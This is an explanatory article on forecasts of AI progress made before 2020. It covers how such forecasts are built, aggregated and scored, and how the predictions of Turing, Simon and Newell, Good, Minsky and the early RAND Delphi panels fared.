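# Forecasts of AI progress made before 2020 and how they fared

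## What an AI forecast consists of

A forecast of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about what AI will be able to do and when. The British mathematician Alan Turing made one in 1950, before the field had a name. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that by 2018 the research project AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions about the arrival of human-level AI. The paper also counts 19 surveys on the same question.

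Computer scientists, operations researchers, roboticists, economists and philosophers all made such forecasts, often without building on one another's work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted and researchers checked, identifies the lack of resolved forecasts as a weakness of the field. A forecast resolves when, by stated criteria, its event has happened or has failed to happen in time. Until then, nobody can tell how well the method behind it worked. Forecasts made before 2020 are old enough to check, at least in part, so their record can help in judging forecasting methods.

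### Target, date and method

Suppose someone writes in 1990 that a computer has a 50% chance of beating the world chess champion by 2000, because the ratings of the best programs have been climbing steadily. The forecast's *target*, the event or quantity it is about, is a win over the champion. The forecast attaches a probability to a date, and its *horizon* is the ten years between the writing and that date. Its *method* is to extend a past trend. Each part can fail separately. A forecaster may use a sound method but choose a target so vague that nobody can tell whether the forecast came true, or may name the right year for reasons unrelated to what happened.

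Chess makes a good target for a forecast because the rules are fixed, the champion is a known person, and match results are recorded, so people will agree about who won. Players also have Elo ratings, which are based on their results against other rated players, so an observer can see how far the best program is from the champion long before they play each other. A forecaster still has to specify some details, such as whether winning a single game is enough and how much time each side has to think.

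Human-level intelligence has been the most common target of AI forecasts, but no metric exists for progress toward it, as Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) note in their research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress*. Surveys usually call it high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and each words it differently. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought that they should perhaps have explained "most", which could mean most professions or the professions in which most people work. A machine that could drive, sell, clean and keep accounts might do the work of a large share of workers while covering few professions.

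*‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who write forecasting questions, recommends a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and give a definite answer. A clairvoyant could say who will win a chess match, but if asked whether the United States will decline as a world power, they would first have to ask what the questioner meant. The same is true of a question about human-level AI unless the forecaster supplies a criterion.

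An event can satisfy the wording of a question's criteria without being the kind of event the question was meant to cover. *best practices*, a set of notes on question writing, gives the example of a question on whether a government will have nationalised an AI laboratory by 2024. If the United States took over Ford for its car factories, the answer might technically be yes, even though the question was not meant to be about car manufacturing.

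Vague targets also make forecasters seem further apart than they are. One may be predicting when a machine will be able to do a job, another when firms will have adopted such machines, and a third when society will have changed as a result. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over dates to such differences, but not all of it, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

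Many early forecasts gave the date as a period, such as "within ten years", with no indication of how sure the forecaster was. In later surveys, respondents give probabilities, either by naming the year by which an event has a given chance of happening or by estimating its chance of happening by a given year. Both kinds of answer are points on a cumulative distribution, a curve that starts near zero and rises as the years pass.

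### Judgmental and statistical methods

Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, sort forecasting methods by whether they draw on opinions or data. A *judgmental* forecast is based on people's opinions. It may be one expert's statement, a poll, the price in a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events, or the result of the Delphi technique, in which experts answer an anonymous survey over several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers before revising their own. A *statistical* forecast is based on data. The most common statistical method is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster fits a line or curve to past measurements and extends it to predict a future date.

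One recommended way to choose between judgmental and quantitative forecasting methods is to check first whether there are enough objective data for a statistical analysis, and to use judgment if there are not. *Selecting Forecasting Methods* (2012), a review of earlier research, supports this approach, concluding that quantitative methods are more accurate than judgmental ones when there are enough data.

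AI forecasters seldom work in conditions that suit either unaided judgment or extrapolation. According to Green and colleagues, unaided judgment is most likely to be useful when forecasters know the situation and get good feedback on their accuracy, as weather forecasters and bridge players do. Someone who predicts human-level AI in forty years must wait decades for that feedback and may die before it arrives. Extrapolation needs a series of measurements, which exists for chess ratings and computing power but not for intelligence in general. It also assumes that whatever drove the past trend will continue to drive it, and the errors can be large when that assumption is wrong.

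In practice the two kinds overlap. Forecasters can use a chart of computing power to estimate the year in which a computer will perform a certain number of operations per second. But they must judge whether that number is enough for intelligence, and a small change in that judgment can move the date by more than any refinement of the chart. Surveys collect opinions, but they also use statistics to summarize them.

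### From many answers to one year

Survey respondents commonly each give the years by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that the target will exist. As an invented example, here are five people's answers to a survey held in 2020.

| Person | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 2030 | 2040 |
| B | 2025 | 2035 | 2050 |
| C | 2030 | 2045 | 2090 |
| D | 2035 | 2060 | 2080 |
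| E | 2100 | 2500 | 4000 |
| **Median** | **2030** | **2045** | **2080** |
| **Mean** | **2043** | **2134** | **2452** |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by date. The group's median forecast is therefore 2030, 2045 and 2080. No member gave that forecast, since the first two years are C's and the last is D's.

The mean is the sum of the years divided by five. For the 50% column it is 2134, 74 years after the latest answer other than E's. If E had answered 5000 instead of 2500, the mean would have been 2634 and the median would still have been 2045. The mean is pulled late because respondents can choose a year far in the future but not one before the survey. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year up to 5000, and they give this as the reason their medians are always earlier than their means.

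Real answers can be more extreme than E's. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw data from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Respondents to one question estimated how many years would pass before there was a 50% chance of full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years.

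Some respondents answer "never", and a survey's organisers have to decide how to count those answers. Müller and Bostrom left them out of their averages. If E had ticked "never" in the 50% column and the organisers had dropped the answer, the median of the remaining four would be 2040 instead of 2045. The group would look more confident even though its most doubtful member had become more doubtful. Counting "never" as later than any date keeps the median at 2045.

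For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues collected three points from each respondent, each pairing a year with a probability. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's points by minimizing the squared gaps between curve and points, then averaged all the curves year by year. The group's 50% year is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%. Adamczewski objects that a gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but not, in general, through three. He found that the choice of curve made little difference to the overall result, but that the choice between the mean and the median of the probabilities made a large difference.

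To see where that difference arises, suppose the five invented people's curves put the chance by 2045 at 95%, 80%, 50%, 25% and 2%. The average is just over 50%, so this method gives nearly the same 50% year as the median does. E has little effect on that year, because one person in five can lower an average of probabilities by at most 20 percentage points. E has a much larger effect on the 90% year. Even with the other four certain, the average reaches 90% only when E's own probability reaches 50%, which happens in 2500, whereas the median of the 90% answers was 2080. A few extreme respondents therefore have a fairly small effect on a survey's middle date under either method, but its 90% date may depend heavily on the method.

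### Scoring a forecast

Once enough targets have resolved, it is possible to score the forecaster. The usual measure comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters at the US Weather Bureau to say something other than what they believed. In the form now most common, the Brier score is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

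where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. (Brier's own version counts the gap for the event and again for its absence, and so runs from 0 to 2.)

Take three more invented forecasts: a 90% chance that a program will beat the champion at some game by a given date, a 70% chance that a robot will fold laundry, and a 20% chance that a program will write a hit song. The program wins its game, and the other two events do not happen. The squared gaps are:

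- (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49
- (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The three squared errors add up to 0.54, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.18. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25, because (0.5 − 1)², the squared error when an event happens, and (0.5 − 0)², the squared error when it does not, both equal 0.25. The forecaster with 0.18 did better than that, despite one bad miss.

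If the same forecaster had rounded the three probabilities to 100%, 100% and 0%, the score would have been worse, at about 0.33. Brier remarks that a forecaster who hopes to win by writing down only zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". A person who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by forecasting 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming certainty.

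But a score below 0.25 does not always show skill. In Brier's example it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would score 0.21 on the modern scale without distinguishing the rainy occasions from the dry ones. Weather forecasters know roughly how often it rains and can use that rate as a baseline, but nobody has a comparable rate for how often machines gain new abilities.

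The score suits old AI forecasts badly in other ways too. "Within ten years" contains no probability, and treating it as a certainty gives every such forecast either the best or the worst possible score. A single forecast is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten, and it takes many resolved questions to distinguish a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. A forecast that something will happen by 2050 can come true in 2030 but cannot be proven false before 2050, so scoring a batch of forecasts early biases the results toward successes.

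### The nine cases

Several of the best-known forecasts before 2020 relied on judgment. Turing gave his own opinion, and Herbert Simon and Allen Newell gave theirs to operations researchers. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at RAND asked groups of experts for their opinions, as did the machine intelligence researcher Donald Michie. Decades later, the organisers of AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, did the same, followed by Müller and Bostrom and by Grace and colleagues.

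Others worked from data. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated the ratings of chess programs in a 1995 textbook. The roboticist Hans Moravec related the volume of human nerve tissue to computation, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the AI company OpenAI measured training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne combined experts' opinions with a statistical model. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied other people's predictions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked in their agenda what forecasters should work on next.

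| Date | Authors | Discipline | Method | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | Turing; Simon and Newell; other early AI researchers | Mathematics, operations research, computer science | Personal judgment | A machine that passes for a person in conversation; a computer as world chess champion; general intelligence |
| 1964–1973 | Gordon and Helmer; Michie | Policy research, machine intelligence | Delphi study; one-round poll | Developments in many fields, automation among them; computing with adult human intelligence |
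| From 1995 | Russell and Norvig, among others | Computer science | Extrapolation of performance | Scores in chess and other measurable tasks |
| 1998–2018 | Moravec; Amodei and Hernandez | Robotics, machine learning | Extrapolation of computing power | Computers to match the human brain; training compute |
| 2006–2013 | Organisers of AI@50; Müller and Bostrom; others | Philosophy, AI | Conference polls and expert surveys | Machine simulation of human intelligence; HLMI |
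| 2012 | Armstrong and Sotala | Research on the future of AI | Comparison of 95 published predictions | Human-level AI |
| 2013 | Frey and Osborne | Economics, machine learning | Experts' labels for some occupations, extended to the rest by a statistical model | US jobs that machines could do |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | AI research, political science | Survey of machine learning researchers, with fitted curves | HLMI; full automation of labour; 32 milestones (specific tasks) |
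| 2020 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Technology forecasting and other fields | Delphi study | No event: the questions and methods that forecasters should put first |

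## The predictions of the first AI researchers, 1950 to 1970

### Turing and the imitation game

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, predicted that in about fifty years computers with about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of memory would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. Guessing would be right half the time, so the machine did not have to be indistinguishable from a person. Turing also expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

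Turing's forecast includes a date, a time limit and a pass mark, which is more than most later forecasts of human-level AI include. The 70% is the interrogator's maximum chance of correctly telling the machine from the human. Turing gave no probability that the forecast would come true.

Turing based his memory figure on estimates of the brain's storage, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought that most of the storage probably held visual impressions, which a machine answering typed questions could do without. He expected engineers to supply the memory and thought that existing machines were probably fast enough. The remaining problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years could write roughly 10⁹ digits if they discarded none of their work. He hoped it would be quicker to write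 a simple program resembling a child's mind and then teach it.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He published the conjecture because he thought conjectures suggest useful lines of research. His friend Robin Gandy called the paper "propaganda", according to Jack Copeland's introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

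By 2000 ordinary desktop computers had the memory Turing had specified, but nobody had written a program that could pass as human in open conversation. Large language models did so in the 2020s, using far more memory than he had allowed. Their developers train them on examples, which is closer to Turing's proposal to teach a "child machine" than to his idea of sixty programmers writing the program by hand.

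### Simon and Newell's ten years

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America. Simon and Newell (1958) published it as joint work under the title *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They argued that programs using heuristics, rules of thumb that help find a solution without guaranteeing one, could tackle problems for which nobody had a practical step-by-step method.

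Their evidence was a handful of programs, and they warned the audience that there were still very few. With J. C. Shaw they had written the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of mathematical theorems. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints their list of other examples, which includes programs that learned to distinguish two letters, played fair checkers, designed small electric motors and composed music. On the strength of these programs and the speed of research, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years:

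- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

The ten years ran out in November 1967. Chess programs were then far weaker than the champion. In the year of the speech, according to *Computers and Chess*, Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 needed eight minutes to look four half-moves ahead. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

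*Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) suggests a 1996 proof as the closest match for the theorem prediction. A program at Argonne National Laboratory proved that Robbins algebras are Boolean, a problem that had puzzled mathematicians for more than 60 years. But the program did not discover the theorem, because the mathematician Herbert Robbins had already posed the problem.

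The music prediction is harder to resolve because Simon and Newell did not specify which critics, or how many, must approve. On a lenient reading, it had nearly come true by the time they made it. They mentioned in the same speech that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that a "competent judge" had found the results aesthetically interesting.

Psychologists did come to describe thinking in terms of computation, but they took longer than ten years. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter, was still running no simulations of thinking in 1969. In 1965–66, staff used its computer for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them on debugging and maintenance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein date wide acceptance to the arrival of personal computers in psychology laboratories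 in the late 1970s.

In a 1994 interview, Simon held that all of the predictions had come true except the one about chess, according to *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002). In emails with Rapaport about the source of the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the set "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make the same predictions again. His verdict is defensible only if one ignores the deadline, which was the end of 1967. By then the chess and theorem predictions had clearly failed, the psychology prediction had very probably failed, and the success of the music prediction was arguable.

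The mathematician Richard Bellman had objected at once in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958). He mocked what he called the Principle of Optimism, by which anyone who wants honour as a prophet should never make a negative prediction. He also thought it irresponsible to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without defining the words. Simon and Newell answered his charges in turn in *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958). According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, they replied that they meant by these words exactly what the words mean when applied to people, which leaves open how anyone would check the claim.

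### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. He wrote that machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, thinks people exaggerate the claim by quoting it alone. Simon wrote in the same passage that he expected people to keep many jobs.

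His reason was comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at, even if someone else is better at everything. In an example Langlois quotes, Simon supposed that computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. A firm would then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers outperformed both. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as operating machinery on rough ground, solving some unusual problems and dealing with others face to face.

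Simon's argument from comparative advantage rules out full automation of labour, but it hardly softens his forecast of what machines would be able to do. Elsewhere in the essay he predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for every human function in organisations. He also wrote that it would be surprising if the brain's problem-solving abilities were not duplicated within the next decade. Neither forecast came true on time.

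Simon's economic reasoning was sound, even though his dates for technical advances were wrong. Langlois finds that the essay's account of the division of work between people and machines held up remarkably well. Simon also correctly expected eyes, hands and legs to be harder to replace than calculation.

### Good and Minsky

The British mathematician I. J. Good named a date several times, and Muehlhauser collected the versions.

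| Year written | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | A machine able to design a better one, followed by explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | More probably than not within the twentieth century |
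| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

The 1959 estimate was conditional on the machine arriving within a hundred years, which Good thought likely. In 1962 he said the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he thought, building a machine like a baby would mostly take more money, and building a baby Newton would take slightly more still. People could then educate the baby Newton and have it design its successor. He put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or between about $50 million and $5 billion.

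Good was unusual in giving ranges and odds. Between 1959 and 1970 he moved his central date from 1979 to 1994, so the machine he predicted went from 20 years away to 24. His ranges were still too narrow, since the last of them ended in 2004 and no such machine existed by then.

Marvin Minsky, who later co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. Minsky lived until 2016, but the word "may" makes the statement almost impossible to refute. He was more definite in 1967, when he said he was convinced that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, this should have happened by the late 1990s, but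 it did not.

At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person, and that eventually it could read handwriting faster too. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, pointed out the problem with undated forecasts when he replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

### The quotation in Life

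The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that within months after that it would reach genius level. Darrach added that other researchers thought this a little wishful and said they would need 15 years.

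Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found that Daniel Crevier and Pamela McCorduck, in their histories of AI, report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal at the time. He also found a later interview in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, told McCorduck that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Raphael also said the team never demonstrated the robot for Darrach, because they were changing computer systems during his visit.

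Darrach's article misspelled the robot's name as "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also claimed that with the right equipment the robot could explore the moon for months without direction from Earth, but according to Crevier it could barely negotiate straight corridors.

Minsky's account of what he did believe in 1970 has weaker support. He recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years to build. But the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, and the earliest similar remark by McCarthy from 1977. Both men may have become more cautious by then, so Minsky's 1967 forecast is safer to judge him by.

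### Why they expected quick progress

Simon and Newell extrapolated from a few years of work in which programs had begun to do things people regarded as signs of intelligence. After the Logic Theorist came their General Problem Solver, which compared its present position with its goal and looked for steps that would reduce the difference. According to *Allen Newell*, a chapter of *This Could Be Important*, the two programs seemed to confirm an idea dating back to Aristotle, that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence. If reasoning was the hardest thing people did, a machine that could reason had already overcome the main obstacle.

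Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought a few underlying principles governed all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other tasks. So Newell, Shaw and Simon treated chess programs as an indication of progress in building intelligent mechanisms. Feigenbaum and McCorduck note that there was already evidence against this belief, since many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

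The programs that eventually won at chess were of little use for other tasks. In a review of a history of computer chess, McCarthy complained that the people who wrote tournament programs had rejected mechanisms from which researchers would have learned much about intelligence. A person choosing a move in three minutes has to understand which lines are worth considering, but a fast enough computer can examine so many lines that it needs much less of that understanding.

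Researchers also underestimated how long it would take to find out how people think, and some thought the hardware was nearly good enough. Minsky said in 1961 that the IBM 704, with a larger memory, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine.

Some researchers expected slower progress. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) thought it entirely possible that machines would outdo the brain in most of its functions "in due course". He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps 15 years for people and computers to work as partners, but he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines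 smarter than people were a long way off. Most early AI papers forecast no dates, and Muehlhauser suspects that the doubters had less motive to publish their views. The surviving forecasts may therefore make the first generation look more optimistic than it was.

### Dreyfus's objection

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, that attacked the claim that early programs were evidence of progress towards general intelligence. He argued that success on simple problems did not show that the same methods would work on harder ones. A method that solves a small version of a problem may be useless for the full version.

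One reason is that the number of possibilities can grow much faster than the problem. According to *Computers and Chess*, the MANIAC I computer took 12 minutes to search four moves deep in a simplified chess without bishops. Adding the bishops, a small change to the rules, would have raised the time fifteenfold, to three hours.

Another difficulty was that programmers of the time had to specify what the machine should do, and people often cannot specify how they do things themselves. *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (Burck, 1964) quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT, who observed that a person who recognises a pattern has classified what they see but often does not know on what basis. This doubt came from inside the field, since Selfridge had co-written the letter-recognition program that Simon and Newell cited in 1957.

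Defenders of AI could reply that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with enough memory and time it can carry out any process that someone can describe exactly. If the brain is a machine, a computer can in principle imitate it. Shannon accepted this in 1961 but pointed out that nobody could describe the brain in the necessary detail. The reply therefore answers the claim that computers will never think, but it doesn't help predict when they will. In the same discussion, McCarthy answered similar doubts from Pierce by objecting that Pierce's picture was static and assumed the computers and practices of the day. That is a fair warning against treating present limits as permanent, though it doesn't help with predicting a date either.

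Few researchers answered Dreyfus directly, and historians disagree about whether he deserved an answer. McCorduck's account gave Muehlhauser the impression that Dreyfus was badly informed and that the field was right to ignore him. Crevier and others thought Dreyfus was right on many points, though he tended to overstate his case and his tone was unhelpful. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report and agreed with Crevier. He also found that the few replies often misrepresented what Dreyfus had written.

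Dreyfus was right that the methods of the 1960s would not extend to general intelligence, but his claims were wrong if taken literally. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", although he made clear elsewhere in his report that he meant one programmed with the techniques of the time, which used explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Digital computers now recognise images, translate and hold conversations, using neural networks that learn patterns nobody has written down. Shannon came closer to this in 1961, when he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function. Chess is also evidence against a broad version of Dreyfus's objection, because search programs went from weak play to championship play once computers were fast enough.

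Dreyfus's critique gave no date, so it cannot be scored against Simon's or Good's forecasts. Muehlhauser also admits that he read it knowing how the next fifty years had gone and cannot be sure it would have persuaded him in 1965. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) included Dreyfus's criticism and the 1956 Dartmouth conference, an early gathering of AI researchers, among its five case studies. It concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that their judgment of when AI will be developed is poor.

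### The retreat after 1973

Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. He found that few experts after that discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had seen the early forecasts fail. Programs that impressed people on simplified problems did not work on larger ones. In 1973 the Lighthill report led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities, and according to some histories, American military funding fell at about the same time.

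Lost funding does not fully explain why researchers retreated from forecasting. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher and historian of the field, describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", when the prospect of useful applications sustained funding. The excitement was about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser concludes that this second wave of hype had little to do with human-level AI. At a 1984 panel, near the height of the hype, senior researchers reminded their colleagues of the earlier predictions and warned that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter".

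The collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The compilers may have missed others, since they mostly gathered forecasts that were easy to find. All three predictions came from extrapolating computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, a method that did not depend on how well any existing program worked.

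## The first Delphi studies and polls, 1964 to 1973

The founders of AI had made their predictions individually, in speeches and essays. RAND, a policy research institute in California, tried to collect expert opinion more systematically. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) surveyed six panels of experts about science, population growth, automation, space travel, war prevention and weapons over the next fifty years.

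Governments already planned schools, cities and weapons decades ahead, so guesses about the distant future shaped decisions whether or not anyone had examined them. Gordon and Helmer found almost no tested methods of long-range forecasting. Until someone had a theory that could predict such things, they thought it better to gather guesses carefully from people who knew the subject.

### How the Delphi technique works

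The Delphi technique seeks a joint opinion from experts through rounds of anonymous questionnaires instead of the usual meeting. Gordon and Helmer wanted to weaken three influences that distort meetings: persuasive speakers with poor arguments, people's reluctance to abandon an opinion they have stated in public, and the pull of the majority. Meetings also let people hear about things they had overlooked. Organisers try to preserve this benefit by including the experts' reasons in the summaries they send out between rounds.

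Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. On the science panel the rounds went as follows:

1. The experts listed inventions and breakthroughs that they thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The organisers merged the lists into 49 items.
2. For each item, the experts divided their probability among a series of periods running to 2013 and beyond. The organisers worked out the year by which each person gave the item a 50% chance. They then took the median of those years and the quartiles, the two dates between which the middle half of the answers fell.
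3. The organisers announced the ten items on which the panel roughly agreed and invited objections. They chose 17 of the others, reworded some of them, reported the state of opinion and asked for new dates. Anyone whose date fell outside the majority's range had to give a reason.
4. The experts saw the majority's view together with the minority's reasons, and estimated again.

Gordon and Helmer followed two items through the rounds. The figures are medians, with quartiles in brackets.

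| Item | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting hereditary defects by molecular engineering | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

Of about 150 people approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those were RAND staff or consultants. The panels were small, with an average of 14.5 respondents per panel in each round.

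### What the automation panel expected

The automation panel estimated dates for 25 developments. Gordon and Helmer list them in order of median date and give exact medians for a few. The limits of each range in the table below come from the item's place in that order or from its appearance in their sketch of the world in 2000.

| Development | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 | By the mid-1970s computers tracked traffic near large US airports, but far from all aircraft |
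| Direct links from stores to banks, to check credit and record sales | 1974–1979 | Card companies began checking credit electronically in the 1970s |
| Automated searches for legal information | 1974–1979 | The Lexis search service opened in 1973 |
| Office automation that displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Did not happen |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Fluent translation of general text arrived in the 2010s |
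| Widespread automatic decision-making in management and national planning | 1979 | Too vague to resolve |
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1979–2000 | No machine could read and answer a whole test until the 2020s |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | By 2010 | Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers since 2020, on ordinary roads |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | Implants let some paralysed people control a cursor, but do not make anyone more intelligent |
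| World agreements that use the wealth from automation to guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 | Did not happen |

The panel accurately forecast progress in storing records, searching them and passing them between institutions, but it was decades too early on tasks that require a program to understand language or pictures. The IQ item is unusually well specified for its time, since Gordon and Helmer defined comprehension as the ability to answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. But a high score from a recent model means less than the same score from a person, because the model's training data may have included similar questions.

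Doubts about machine translation were already in print when the panel met. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon wrote that first-rate translation would require some primitive notion of meaning, a formidable step that might take time. In 1966 a US advisory committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one. The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects.

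In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, the British researcher Donald Michie (1973) blamed machine translation's problems on the assumption that a machine could translate without understanding the subject. He used an example from Terry Winograd, who wrote a program for conversing in English. City councilmen refuse some women a permit to demonstrate "because they feared violence" or, in another version, "because they advocated revolution". English uses "they" for both groups, but a French translator has to choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun. Grammar does not settle the choice, so the translator needs to know how councilmen and demonstrators tend to behave.

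The automation panel also rated ten remedies for unemployment, such as retraining and a shorter working week. Its members tended to rate the most desirable remedies as the most effective and the most likely to happen. The three ratings may have matched because governments adopt policies that work, or because the panelists were engaging in wishful thinking.

### Agreement and accuracy

The answers in the two-item table drew closer together from round to round, but the procedure could have produced this agreement without making anyone better informed. Anonymity removed the influence of any particular colleague's reputation, though the organisers still told everyone where the majority stood. Only people outside the majority's range had to justify their answers, so the easiest way to finish the questionnaire was to change an answer to fall within that range.

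Gordon and Helmer had reworded questions between rounds, and the same people did not answer every time. They could only conjecture that sharper wording had narrowed the ranges of answers, and they were even less sure why the medians had moved. The median for personality drugs moved 67 years earlier in two rounds. Some of that shift may have come from experts who had not changed their minds but were answering a clearer question.

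The panel's final date for correcting hereditary defects was a good one. In 2000 French doctors reported that gene therapy had corrected an inherited immune deficiency in infants. A minority of the panel had expected a later date, or none, on the grounds that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, and this proved mistaken. (If the first trial of such a therapy in 1990 counts instead, the panel's earlier median of 1993 was the better one.)

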